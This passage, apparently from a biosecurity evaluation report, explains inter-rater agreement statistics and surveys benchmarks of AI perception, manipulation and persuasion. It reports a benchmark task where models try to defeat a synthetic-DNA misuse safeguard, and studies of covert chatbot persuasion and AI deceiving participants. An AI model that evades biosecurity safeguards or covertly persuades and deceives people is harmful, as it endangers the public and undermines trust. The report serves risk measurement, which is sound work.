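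On a numerical scale, alpha can give large disagreements more weight, usually by squaring the distance between ratings. A disagreement between 2 and 4 then counts four times as much as one between 3 and 4. Alpha can also be calculated with missing labels, as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) notes, which helps when each expert rates only some of the tasks.

People disagree about how high alpha should be. A common rule in the social sciences is to rely on data with an alpha above 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient scale, on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". One assessor could therefore call an alpha of 0.62 substantial while another discards the data.

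Alpha is also unstable in small samples. In a toy example from *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), with six items rated three times each, changing one label lowers percentage agreement from 94.4% to 88.9% and alpha from 0.7 to 0.24. Cohen's kappa, a related statistic, can also be low when raters mostly agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

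Statisticians dispute whether this is a flaw, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) summarises the two positions. Gwet objects that the correction treats every rating as random, while Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is always hard to achieve when the subjects are very similar. Kraemer's point seems more useful for hazardous tasks. Almost every cyber task has a manipulation demand of zero, and two raters who write zero 50 times have not shown that they could tell a 2 from a 4. The sensible course is to publish alpha, the percentage agreement and the number of times raters used each label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement beside alpha because safety ratings are often nearly all "no".

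### The OECD's two exercises

In July 2022, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists whether AI could do 13 tasks from German and US tests that certify workers in six occupations. According to the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, the experts rated each task from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it") in steps of 25 percentage points, or chose "Don't know". The tasks' average ratings ranged from 10% to 92%.

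The OECD counted ratings of 0% and 25% as no, and 75% and 100% as yes. By this count, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine tasks, four yes and five no. The OECD calls this "full consensus", which is generous because up to five experts could have dissented on each task. If 12 people chose yes or no by coin toss, we would expect a majority that large on 77% of tasks, or about ten of the 13. The comparison is inexact because the experts could also choose 50% or "Don't know", and averages as extreme as 10% and 92% require real agreement. Still, the number of majorities is a poor measure of how closely a panel agrees.

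The experts also differed in their general optimism. One expert's average confidence across all the tasks was 30%, another's was 73%, and the other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. An assessor who had hired only one of the 12 could have reported a score as low as 30% or as high as 73%. The four robotics specialists were somewhat more confident than the rest, but four people are too few to show that their expertise was the reason.

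Tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings. For example, the experts' average confidence was 35% for a briefly described manicure and 19% for a chemical hair treatment described in detail. A short description may leave out the hard parts, but a manicure may also simply be easier and safer. The OECD could not separate these explanations. Giving half the experts a short description of a task and the other half a long description of the same task would separate them. If short descriptions do raise ratings, assessments of hazardous work might overrate AI, because assessors have security reasons to keep those descriptions short.

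In September 2022, the OECD tried a different approach with nine of the tasks. It gave the experts videos and revised job analyses, and chose the most relevant capabilities for each task from a list of 18 drawn up by the consultancy McKinsey. The experts rated both the level AI had reached in each capability and the level a person needed for the task. A task's score was the share of its chosen capabilities in which AI met the required level. Later methods such as ADeLe also compare capability with demand, but the approach worked poorly here, as the scores matched the first round for some tasks and moved in the opposite direction for others.

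The experts found the categories unclear. They saw little difference between navigation and mobility, for instance, and the examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" were object detection and temperature. Each capability had only three levels, few of them with concrete examples, and the experts could not tell what "human-level" meant. Some didn't know whether to rate AI's ability in general or its ability within the task, and many answered "Don't know". They asked for at least five levels with clear thresholds, which is how the OECD later built its nine scales. Dividing a task into skills therefore doesn't reduce disagreement if the skill labels are vague, because raters will disagree about what the labels mean.

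### The Stanford ratings

A larger Stanford study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate 844 computer-based tasks on two five-point scales. Alpha was 0.539 for how completely current AI agents could do a task and 0.511 for how much human involvement was feasible, which means disagreement was about half of what random labelling would produce. Both figures are well below 0.667, even though the experts did not have to consider robots or unfamiliar manual skills.

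The way the team collected the ratings makes these figures harder to interpret. At least two experts independently rated each task, and additional reviews then ensured that the standard deviation of its ratings was no more than 1. If two experts had rated a task 1 and 5, a third rating could not have brought the standard deviation that low, so somebody would have had to change or replace a rating. Shao and colleagues don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after these reviews.

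Alpha can be much higher if it is calculated after raters review their disagreements rather than before. Suppose two raters agree on five tasks, one at each level from 1 to 5. They are one level apart on three more, with ratings of (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5), and three levels apart on the last two, with ratings of (1, 4) and (2, 5). Krippendorff's alpha, using squared distances, is 0.45. If a review persuades the first rater to change the 1 to a 3 and the 2 to a 4 on those last two tasks, alpha rises to 0.84, even though neither rater has become better at rating.

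Shao and colleagues' alpha of 0.539 is best read as an upper estimate of how closely two such experts would agree without a review. If they calculated it before the reviews, it measures how well independent experts agreed, and the final ratings are more consistent. If they calculated it afterwards, the experts' independent agreement was probably lower.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from vague tasks. One OECD task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part belonged to a cup or a car. Experts who pictured different objects could give different ratings and both be right. A rubric that describes the object, the surroundings and what counts as success can remove most of this disagreement.

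Raters may also make different assumptions about the tools or the actor. The OECD's experts were unsure whether to imagine a general-purpose system or one built for the job, and whether it would work alone or assist a person. In hazardous work, raters could also picture different attackers, which is the problem Zhang's tiers address. A rubric can remove this disagreement too, by specifying the system, budget, time and the person's skill.

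**Differences in expertise** are harder to deal with. Some of the OECD's computer scientists knew little about metalwork or cosmetology and had trouble matching those tasks to what robots could do. Concrete examples for each level help raters use the scale the same way, but a microbiologist can't learn from a rubric what the latest robots can do. A mixed team like the one Dorsey and Oppler recommend can help if the domain specialist judges what the task requires and the AI specialist judges what the system can do.

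The rest of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty. If nobody has tested a system on anything like a task, two well-informed people with the same assumptions can reasonably give different feasibility labels. A rubric that forced them to agree would make the score look more certain than it is. It is better to let each rater give a range, such as "2 to 4", and carry the range through the calculation.

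Assessors can find out how much of the disagreement a rubric could remove by having raters write down their assumptions, then clarifying the task and having them rate it again. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, also lists borderline answers and graders' personal biases among the causes of disagreement. A rater who is harsh on every task is fairly easy to spot because her average will be far from the others', as the two most extreme averages were in the OECD's first round.

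### What one disputed label does to the score

In the yeast example, the system has a manipulation level of 1, and the transfer (task C) demands level 4. If a second rater puts the demand at 2, the system is one level short instead of three. Its chance of success at the transfer becomes 1/(1 + *e*) = 0.27, and manipulation is still the required skill with the lowest chance.

| Manipulation demand of task C | Chance for task C | Mean of the four tasks | Product |
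|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.57 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.098 |

The mean hardly changes, but the project becomes more than five times as likely to succeed. If a company set its threshold at a 5% chance of completing the project, the system would pass with one rater's label and fail with the other's.

A disagreement of the same size can also have no effect on the score. If the raters had disagreed about the *perception* demand of the transfer, with one choosing 2 and the other 4, the lowest chance would still be 0.047 and neither score would change. Alpha treats these two disagreements alike, so a panel with a high alpha could still be divided on the one label that decides the result, and a panel with a low alpha might disagree only about labels that don't affect it. To find out whether a disagreement changes the score, an assessor has to recalculate the score with each rater's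 labels.

The disputed label matters much less if the system can retry the transfer many times, because the transfer is then less of a bottleneck. With 20 independent attempts, the two labels give products of 0.23 and 0.37.

### Combining the ratings

In both of its exercises, the OECD held a three-hour online discussion a week after each survey. Discussion is the best remedy for misunderstandings, since raters can find out that they pictured different things. But it can hide real uncertainty if people give way to a confident colleague. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a single decision-maker can have too much influence, and that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent. Their sample wording for a report describes graders who discuss each disputed question and drop it if they can't agree. Dropping questions is risky in a threat chain, because the tasks that experts can't agree on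 may include the bottleneck. It's safer to collect independent ratings first, calculate alpha from those, and keep them after the discussion.

Averaging uses every rater's opinion, but the result depends on what the assessor averages. If half the raters put the manipulation demand at 2 and half at 4, the average demand is 3, which gives a chance of 0.12. Demands of 2 and 4 give chances of 0.27 and 0.047, and averaging those gives 0.16. The second method is better if the raters disagree about which of two situations is real, since a demand of 3 may describe neither. Even then, the average doesn't show the split, so an assessor should report both original figures.

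**Bayesian combination** gives more weight to raters who seem reliable. Duckworth and colleagues used a version called Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination (IBCC), which turns each rater's record of agreeing with the others into an estimate of reliability, then calculates how probable each label is. Suppose one brewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a task "high" and the others call it "low". If both labels were equally likely at the start, the weights are

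"high": 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

"low": 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

so the probability of "high" is 0.144/0.180, or 80%, although the majority chose "low".

IBCC has no answer key, so if most of the panel shares a misconception, the one person who knows better will look unreliable and get less weight. This could easily happen on a hazardous-task panel with nine biologists and one roboticist. IBCC also pushed Duckworth and colleagues' labels towards the ends of their scale, so their models made smaller errors with plain averages. The researchers still preferred IBCC because averaging treats ordered categories as if they were measurements. For a safety decision, the full set of probabilities is more useful than the single most likely label, which could make a divided panel look unanimous.

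### Language models as raters

Language models are attractive as raters because they can apply a rubric thousands of times at little cost. In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary tests that an automated grader scored laboratory protocols about as well as human experts, but they called for a more rigorous study.

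Lee and colleagues' later RAND report, which had language models grade AI agents' attempts to use biological software, is less reassuring. For each item in the rubric, the team prepared one transcript that met the criterion and one that didn't, and a biologist reviewed them all. It tried 14 models as judges and combined them into juries of three that decided by majority vote. It then ran each judge in the chosen juries ten times on every transcript:

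| Set of transcripts | Number | Alpha between judges | Jury accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, first target | 18 | 0.554 | 88.9% |
| Protein design, second target | 18 | 0.515 | 66.7% |
| Variant prediction, first target | 16 | 0.605 | 62.5% |
| Variant prediction, second target | 16 | 0.077 | 68.8% |

The jury with the highest agreement had the lowest accuracy. Lee and colleagues caution against treating a high alpha as a sign of quality, because judges that make the same mistakes will agree on wrong answers. Judges can correct each other when their mistakes differ. On the last set, the judges agreed little more than chance would predict, yet the jury was more accurate than any of its members, which scored between 56.2% and 62.5%.

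These differences are small, however, and only the first jury was clearly better than guessing. Half the transcripts in each set met their criterion, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 68.8% is 11 out of 16, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in ten.

Claude Opus 4.1 judged each transcript in the last set ten times and never changed its verdict on any of them, but it was right on only 62.5%. GPT-5 Nano was fully consistent on only half of the transcripts it judged. These judges were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better, but an assessor would still have to check them against human labels.

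### When there is only one rater

Measuring agreement requires at least two raters. In a human trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous biological project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Several experts helped write a rubric with 14 weighted pass-or-fail indicators, but only one specialist applied it.

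The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, and one plan in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If a second specialist had given that plan 20 instead, the group's average would have been 3.0, so the apparent difference between the models depends heavily on one specialist's score for one plan. Beam's developer, Reflection, acknowledges that the sample is small and the outlier significant, and concludes only that neither model gave novices material help.

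That conclusion also depends on the specialist, because a more lenient grader might have passed indicators in some of the plans that scored zero. A second specialist would have had to make 280 pass-or-fail judgements, a modest amount of work compared with recruiting and supervising 20 participants. Alpha would have been unstable with so many failures, so the two graders' scores for each plan would have been more informative than alpha.

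### What to report beside a score

McCaslin and colleagues developed their standard in consultation with 23 experts. Under it, developers who use human graders should report the graders' number, qualifications and recruitment, what instructions they followed, whether they knew who had written each answer, how many graded each one, and how they settled disagreements. Developers who use automated grading should report whether anyone compared the grader with human experts or another model. Stating whether agreement was high is enough to meet the minimum standard, but full credit requires a suitable statistic. Safety decisions should require that statistic too, since "high" could mean 90% agreement on a list where almost every label is the same.

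The same details are useful for demand and feasibility labels. Assessors should also report which system and actor the raters had in mind, how many times the raters used each label, and alpha for the labels given before any discussion. Most importantly, they should report the range of scores that the individual raters' labels produce and name the tasks responsible for it.

In the brewery example, the system has a 2% chance of completing the project under the panel's median labels, and a 2% to 10% chance under the five raters' individual labels. The whole difference comes from the manipulation demand of the transfer, which two raters put at 2 because they assumed the flasks had wide necks. The brewery could resolve the disagreement by checking whether its flasks do.

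## Which labelled skills benchmarks test, and which tasks they leave out

Assessors of hazardous work usually can't check their labels by observing the work directly, so they have to use benchmarks, which cover the three skills unevenly. Models now do very well at answering questions about laboratory images and at persuading strangers by text. Hardly any benchmarks test dexterity directly, and many that seem to test it measure planning instead.

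### Perception

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the best-known test of practical laboratory judgement. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about things that go wrong in laboratory work. Many include images, and many came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. For the human baseline, experts answered questions in their own specialities that they hadn't helped write or review.

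In April 2025, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts on the VCT, and OpenAI's o3 outscored about 95%. By the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 54%, higher than every individual expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives the newer model's score as about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

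These totals mix perception with knowledge, but they do allow a rough lower limit for the image questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version of the VCT with 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 61% of those 279 right, it gave about 170 correct answers. Even if it answered all 107 text-only questions correctly, it must also have got about 63 of the image questions right, or 37%. Experts probably score about 22% on the image questions, since they averaged 21.1% on the text-only part and 21.6% on the whole test. The model is therefore very likely ahead on the image questions too. (This ignores questions that the model refused, which SecureBio leaves out of the score.)

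A model might still get some image questions right without looking at the image. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version designed to resist shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score. Removing the images would be a more direct check. The drop in score would show how much the model relies on perception, and the remaining score would come from knowledge, reasoning and guessing.

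Even a perfect score on image questions would demonstrate only part of the perception that laboratory work requires. Each question indicates that something needs explaining, and somebody has already pointed the camera at it. A person in a laboratory has to decide where to look and when, and nearly everything they see is normal. Batalis (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, writing that a model's ability to find errors added to a published protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment.

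A model's warnings are much less reliable when faults are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of contaminated yeast flasks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On a test where half the photographs show contamination, 90% of its warnings are correct. In a brewery with 200 flasks, of which 10 are contaminated, the same model would give 9 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong even with the same error rates. A benchmark could measure this by mixing a few faults into a long series of ordinary photographs.

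OpenAI's benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks comes closer to everyday conditions. OpenAI points out that earlier benchmarks often use images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations in daily work. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme-design company. The AI receives microscope images, pictures of gels and bacterial colonies, and instrument readings. These raw data are harder to interpret than a tidy figure, but they still include only what someone chose to record.

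### Manipulation

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Turner quotes at length, describes a test of laboratory work from start to finish. Sequitur Research, an outside group, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design two levels of checks on the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no guidance once a run had started.

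Turner quotes the design but does not give a score. OpenAI also had no indicative threshold for a worrying result, so it is unclear what a high score would have changed.

In a simulation, a language model handles samples by issuing commands, and the simulator's rules determine the results. If those rules leave out unsteady hands, air bubbles, stuck lids and contamination by microbes, the model can't fail because of them. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of what someone could do with second-hand equipment in a spare room.

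Some robotics tests look more physical. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm in 23 task set-ups. Ten contain a hazard that the robot can deal with before finishing the job, such as a power strip beside a plant that needs watering. Eight are similar tasks without a hazard. The other five are requests the robot should refuse, such as cutting a battery with a knife.

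The AI model receives images or a text description of the scene and chooses what the arm should do. Depending on the set-up, it picks from a menu of skills such as grasping and pouring, specifies gripper positions, or writes code. Separate motion-planning software then moves the arm. When a model chooses "grasp", that software supplies most of the dexterity, so the benchmark mostly tests whether grasping was the right decision. The simulated physics is also simple. Liquids are modelled as particles and cables as chains of linked segments, while fire, electricity and chemical reactions exist only as rules about where objects may be. For example, flour too close to a flame counts as dangerous but never catches fire.

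The benchmark is good at measuring the gap between seeing a danger and acting on it. In one cutting task, GPT-4o mini identified the danger to a person in all 100 attempts, but it never asked for help, and every attempt ended unsafely. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so this is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it shows that a model can score perfectly on perception and still fail every attempt at a task.

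Zhang and colleagues score completion and safety separately, then count the share of attempts that achieve both:

Safe success = (1/*N*) Σ (completed<sub>i</sub> × safe<sub>i</sub>)

Each term is 1 or 0 for attempt *i*. The combined figure is necessary because a robot that refuses every task would have a perfect safety rate but complete nothing. It also can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If a robot completes 60% of its attempts and ends 60% of them safely, it could do both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of attempts. For an assessment of misuse, the completion rate alone may matter more, because an attacker may not care whether the robot endangers somebody.

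*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare test on real laboratory equipment. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, wrote the program for a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. The model calculated the volumes, using a manufacturer's instructions and webcam photographs. A human assistant told it what was in the containers and passed back any error messages. The robot correctly assembled a piece of harmless DNA in all three attempts, which sequencing confirmed.

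The model did better on the real robot than in the simulator, so a simulated test can underrate a model as well as overrate it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its own work in the simulator, whereas with the real robot the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran.

The three successes show that a "high manipulation" label can become wrong for anyone who has a liquid-handling robot, but not that the model could transfer yeast with an ordinary robot arm. The robot has fixed places for its containers and needs almost no dexterity from whoever programs it, so its makers have removed the bottleneck, much as Kiva did with stickers on a warehouse floor. An assessor should record whether the AI model, the machine's design or a human assistant supplied the dexterity in a test.

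### Social skill

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger because researchers can test it safely on real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

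The human baselines are unusually strong. They include the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
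|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't improve their persuasiveness by a statistically significant amount. The AI's lead over them fell to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters originally took about 95 seconds to write 54.

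The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, so an assessor's rating should depend on how much the task lets it say. For a text chat with a patient stranger, the AI belongs above the best humans in the study. For a task that allows only one short email, the evidence supports a level closer to theirs, which is still very high. The study doesn't test phone calls or meetings.

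In the fourth experiment, the AI tried to persuade participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

In these experiments the conversation had already begun, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used. After a four-week introduction, one version spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A separate group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

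Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. Part of the reason for the difference is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people with the covert chatbot, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make this more likely.

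Lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the topic, its average effect on the other 60% was about 0.034/0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The instruction to stay subtle probably accounts for much of the rest, because it limited the chatbot to raising the subject in passing, at most once a session. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar instruction to favour it, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Getting someone's attention is therefore a separate task, and a persuasion score measured on paid participants leaves it out.

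The social tasks more relevant to hazardous work are recruiting helpers, deceiving outsiders and coordinating a group. Persuasion scores are a better proxy for some of these tasks than for others.

**Deception** has the best support. Participants in the Hackenburg study could hardly tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. But they had little reason to check. A supplier who doubts a customer can ring the company or ask for documents, such as a genuine licence, that convincing writing can't supply.

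**Recruitment** requires much more from people than a changed opinion or a few pence, and their commitment has to last, because a helper who loses interest halfway through a project may be worse than none. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

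Averages can also understate a recruiter's chances, because a recruiter needs only a few people to agree. If one stranger in 1,000 would say yes and one in 500 would report the approach, contacting 3,000 people gives a 95% chance of at least one recruit, but also a 99.8% chance of at least one report. A persuasion benchmark measures neither of these rare responses, although the attempt's success depends on both.

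Neither study tests **coordination**. Each participant talked to one partner at a time, and nobody had to divide up work, keep to a schedule or settle a dispute between colleagues. The human baseline also left out some relevant experts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators or experienced salespeople might do better.

### Tasks that need little of the three skills

Many hazardous tasks are done entirely on a computer and require little perception, physical manipulation or social skill. Benchmarks cover these tasks relatively well. ABC-Bench has three of them: designing DNA fragments for a standard laboratory method, programming a liquid-handling robot, and trying to defeat a safeguard against the misuse of synthetic DNA.

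Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on the robot program. The experts' average scores were 33% for fragment design, 20% for the robot program and 22% for the safeguard task. The safeguard task was hardest for the models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published method. SecureBio's December report gives a score of 69.8% on a later version of that task for a GPT-6.2 Astra variant without safeguards. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request.

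The human baseline in ABC-Bench is less demanding than the one for persuasion. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task. They could program and had doctorates in relevant fields or equivalent experience, but they received a flat $200 per task and had a limit of five hours. They spent 175 hours on what appear to be 36 submissions, or about 4.9 hours each, so many probably ran out of time. A well-paid expert with two days might have scored much higher. The comparison does show that a model can help a skilled person by saving them several hours of difficult work.

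Choosing the right software is another task of this kind. Lee and colleagues at RAND wrote 61 questions about which specialised program suits a biological task. Thirty-two were plain questions about what a program can do, and 29 placed the choice in a realistic scenario. The researchers asked each question in two formats, one with 53 programs to choose from and one with no options.

Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions with answer options, and only slightly lower without them. This partly addresses Batalis's concern that recognising an answer in a multiple-choice test can be far easier than recalling it. She illustrates the concern by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then offering London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. The models also had web search, so the scores measure finding an answer as much as remembering it.

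All seven models did worse on the scenarios than on the plain questions. Some of the drop came from refusals, which were more common when a question mentioned a risky purpose, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. Lee and colleagues wrote the scenarios separately instead of adding context to the plain questions, so they warn against concluding that models know what programs do but struggle to apply that knowledge. The scenarios may have asked about harder choices. Asking the same question with and without its context would show whether the context itself lowers scores.

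RAND also had AI agents operate two programs. Most agents could do so, but few were fully reliable, and failures often came from a single data-handling error. The researchers gave some agents extra biological information to imitate a more knowledgeable user, but this didn't consistently improve performance. An attacker's tier of domain knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent performs for them, at least when the difficulty lies in the software.

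Models appear weaker at deciding what to do next in a research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time, and graded the agents' next step on 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

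That score probably understates how well the agents could do on typical decisions. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solved trivially, and their criteria follow what one laboratory decided, although another competent laboratory might have chosen differently. They also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could easily supply such a hint, while a novice might not know that one was needed. The same model may therefore help an expert much more than its score suggests.

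### Which kinds of evidence exist

A benchmark can ask questions about a task, have the model do it on a computer or in a simulation, or have it done in the real world. The evidence from the tests above is uneven across these three approaches.

| Skill | Questions | Computer work or simulation | Real people or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Image questions in the VCT | Interpreting raw laboratory data | Webcam photographs in three robot runs |
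| Manipulation | Questions about laboratory methods, which test knowledge of the technique | Simulated laboratory; 23 robot set-ups | Three runs on a liquid-handling robot; demonstrations on two robot arms |
| Social skill: persuasion | Tests of social reasoning | Not needed | Thousands of text conversations |
| Social skill: recruitment and coordination | Little | Little | None in these studies |
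| Little of the three | Choosing software; biological knowledge | ABC-Bench; operating software; choosing experiments | Often not needed |

Benchmarks also cover the stages of a threat chain unevenly. The bacterial benchmark described earlier has questions about all nine of its categories, from the decision to attack to avoiding discovery. But tests that require a model to perform a task, not just answer questions, mostly cover design, data analysis and laboratory planning. All three tasks in ABC-Bench belong to one part of the chain, and Liu and colleagues say that other steps remain untested.

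Developers' own evaluations follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for a life-sciences model. Judging by their titles, four cover protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risks, and the other four cover specific problems in molecular biology. The test of risk knowledge may touch on other stages, but no title mentions obtaining materials, delivery or dealing with people. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra covered knowledge, computer work and refusals, but none had the model persuade a person or handle an object.

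Persuasion and biology each have good tests, but in separate studies. An email that persuades a specialist supplier needs both persuasive writing and technical details that an expert would believe. High scores on the separate tests don't establish whether a model can combine the two skills.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this research, mostly on how benchmark scores connect to real-world risk. The gaps have several causes, and some would be easier to fix than others.

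The most ordinary reason benchmarks rely on text questions is convenience. Writing the VCT took dozens of specialists, but anyone with access to the questions can now run it on a new model at little cost. Testing persuasion requires new conversations with people every time, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend tests that a computer can score objectively and run in large numbers, but these criteria favour tasks whose output is a file. Somebody checking whether a yeast transfer was clean has to wait several days to see what grows in the flask.

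Other tests are too dangerous to run. Researchers can test laboratory skills with a harmless organism, but it is much harder to find a harmless proxy for recruiting someone into a serious crime, because the test would have to measure whether that person is willing to commit the crime.

Some existing tests are not fully public. Lee and colleagues keep their software questions private so that the test stays valid for future models. Turner reports that OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could come up with new biological threats. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, but withheld the specific findings because they could be dangerous. That seems justified, but outsiders can't tell which kinds of ideas the experts tried.

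When a model refuses a task, the benchmark still reports a score, so the gap is easy to overlook. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at the safeguard task in ABC-Bench, so their ability at the most sensitive of its three tasks remains unmeasured. Partial refusals can bias a score. Suppose a model refuses the 40 most hazardous of 100 questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 90% if refusals are excluded, but if it would have answered only 12 of the refused questions correctly, its true ability on the full set is 66%. Testing a version without safeguards avoids the problem, but usually only the developer can provide one. Refusals also slow audits of this research. Turner tried to have AI agents fact-check his review, but nearly every model he used refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

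### What one unlabelled task does to a score

Coverage is the share of important tasks that have a label, a test or both. High coverage can be falsely reassuring. An assessor who has labelled 116 of 117 tasks has 99% coverage, but the remaining task might be the one that stops most people.

The yeast project from earlier had four labelled tasks. The system's mean chance of success on them was 0.57, and the product of the four chances was 0.017. Suppose the brewery realises that it left out a fifth task, noticing during a normal day that a culture needs attention. No benchmark in this section measures that ability, so the system's chance of success on the fifth task could be anything from 0 to 1.

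The four known chances add up to 2.28. The mean of all five tasks therefore lies between

2.28 / 5 = 0.46 and (2.28 + 1) / 5 = 0.66

and the product lies between

0.017 × 0 = 0 and 0.017 × 1 = 0.017.

If *k* labelled tasks have chances that add up to *S*, and *u* tasks are unlabelled, the mean lies between *S*/(*k* + *u*) and (*S* + *u*)/(*k* + *u*). These limits differ by the share of tasks without a label. When one task in a list of 117 has no label, the difference is less than a percentage point, so the mean appears to be known almost exactly. However, the product of all the chances can still be anywhere from zero to the product for the labelled tasks alone.

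Leaving a task out has the same effect as assuming that the system always succeeds at it when task scores are multiplied, or that the task is of average difficulty for the system when they are averaged. Assuming success is the more cautious choice for a safety assessment because it gives the highest possible score for the chain. An assessor who assumes failure because nobody has seen an AI do the task can reduce the estimated risk to zero without any evidence.

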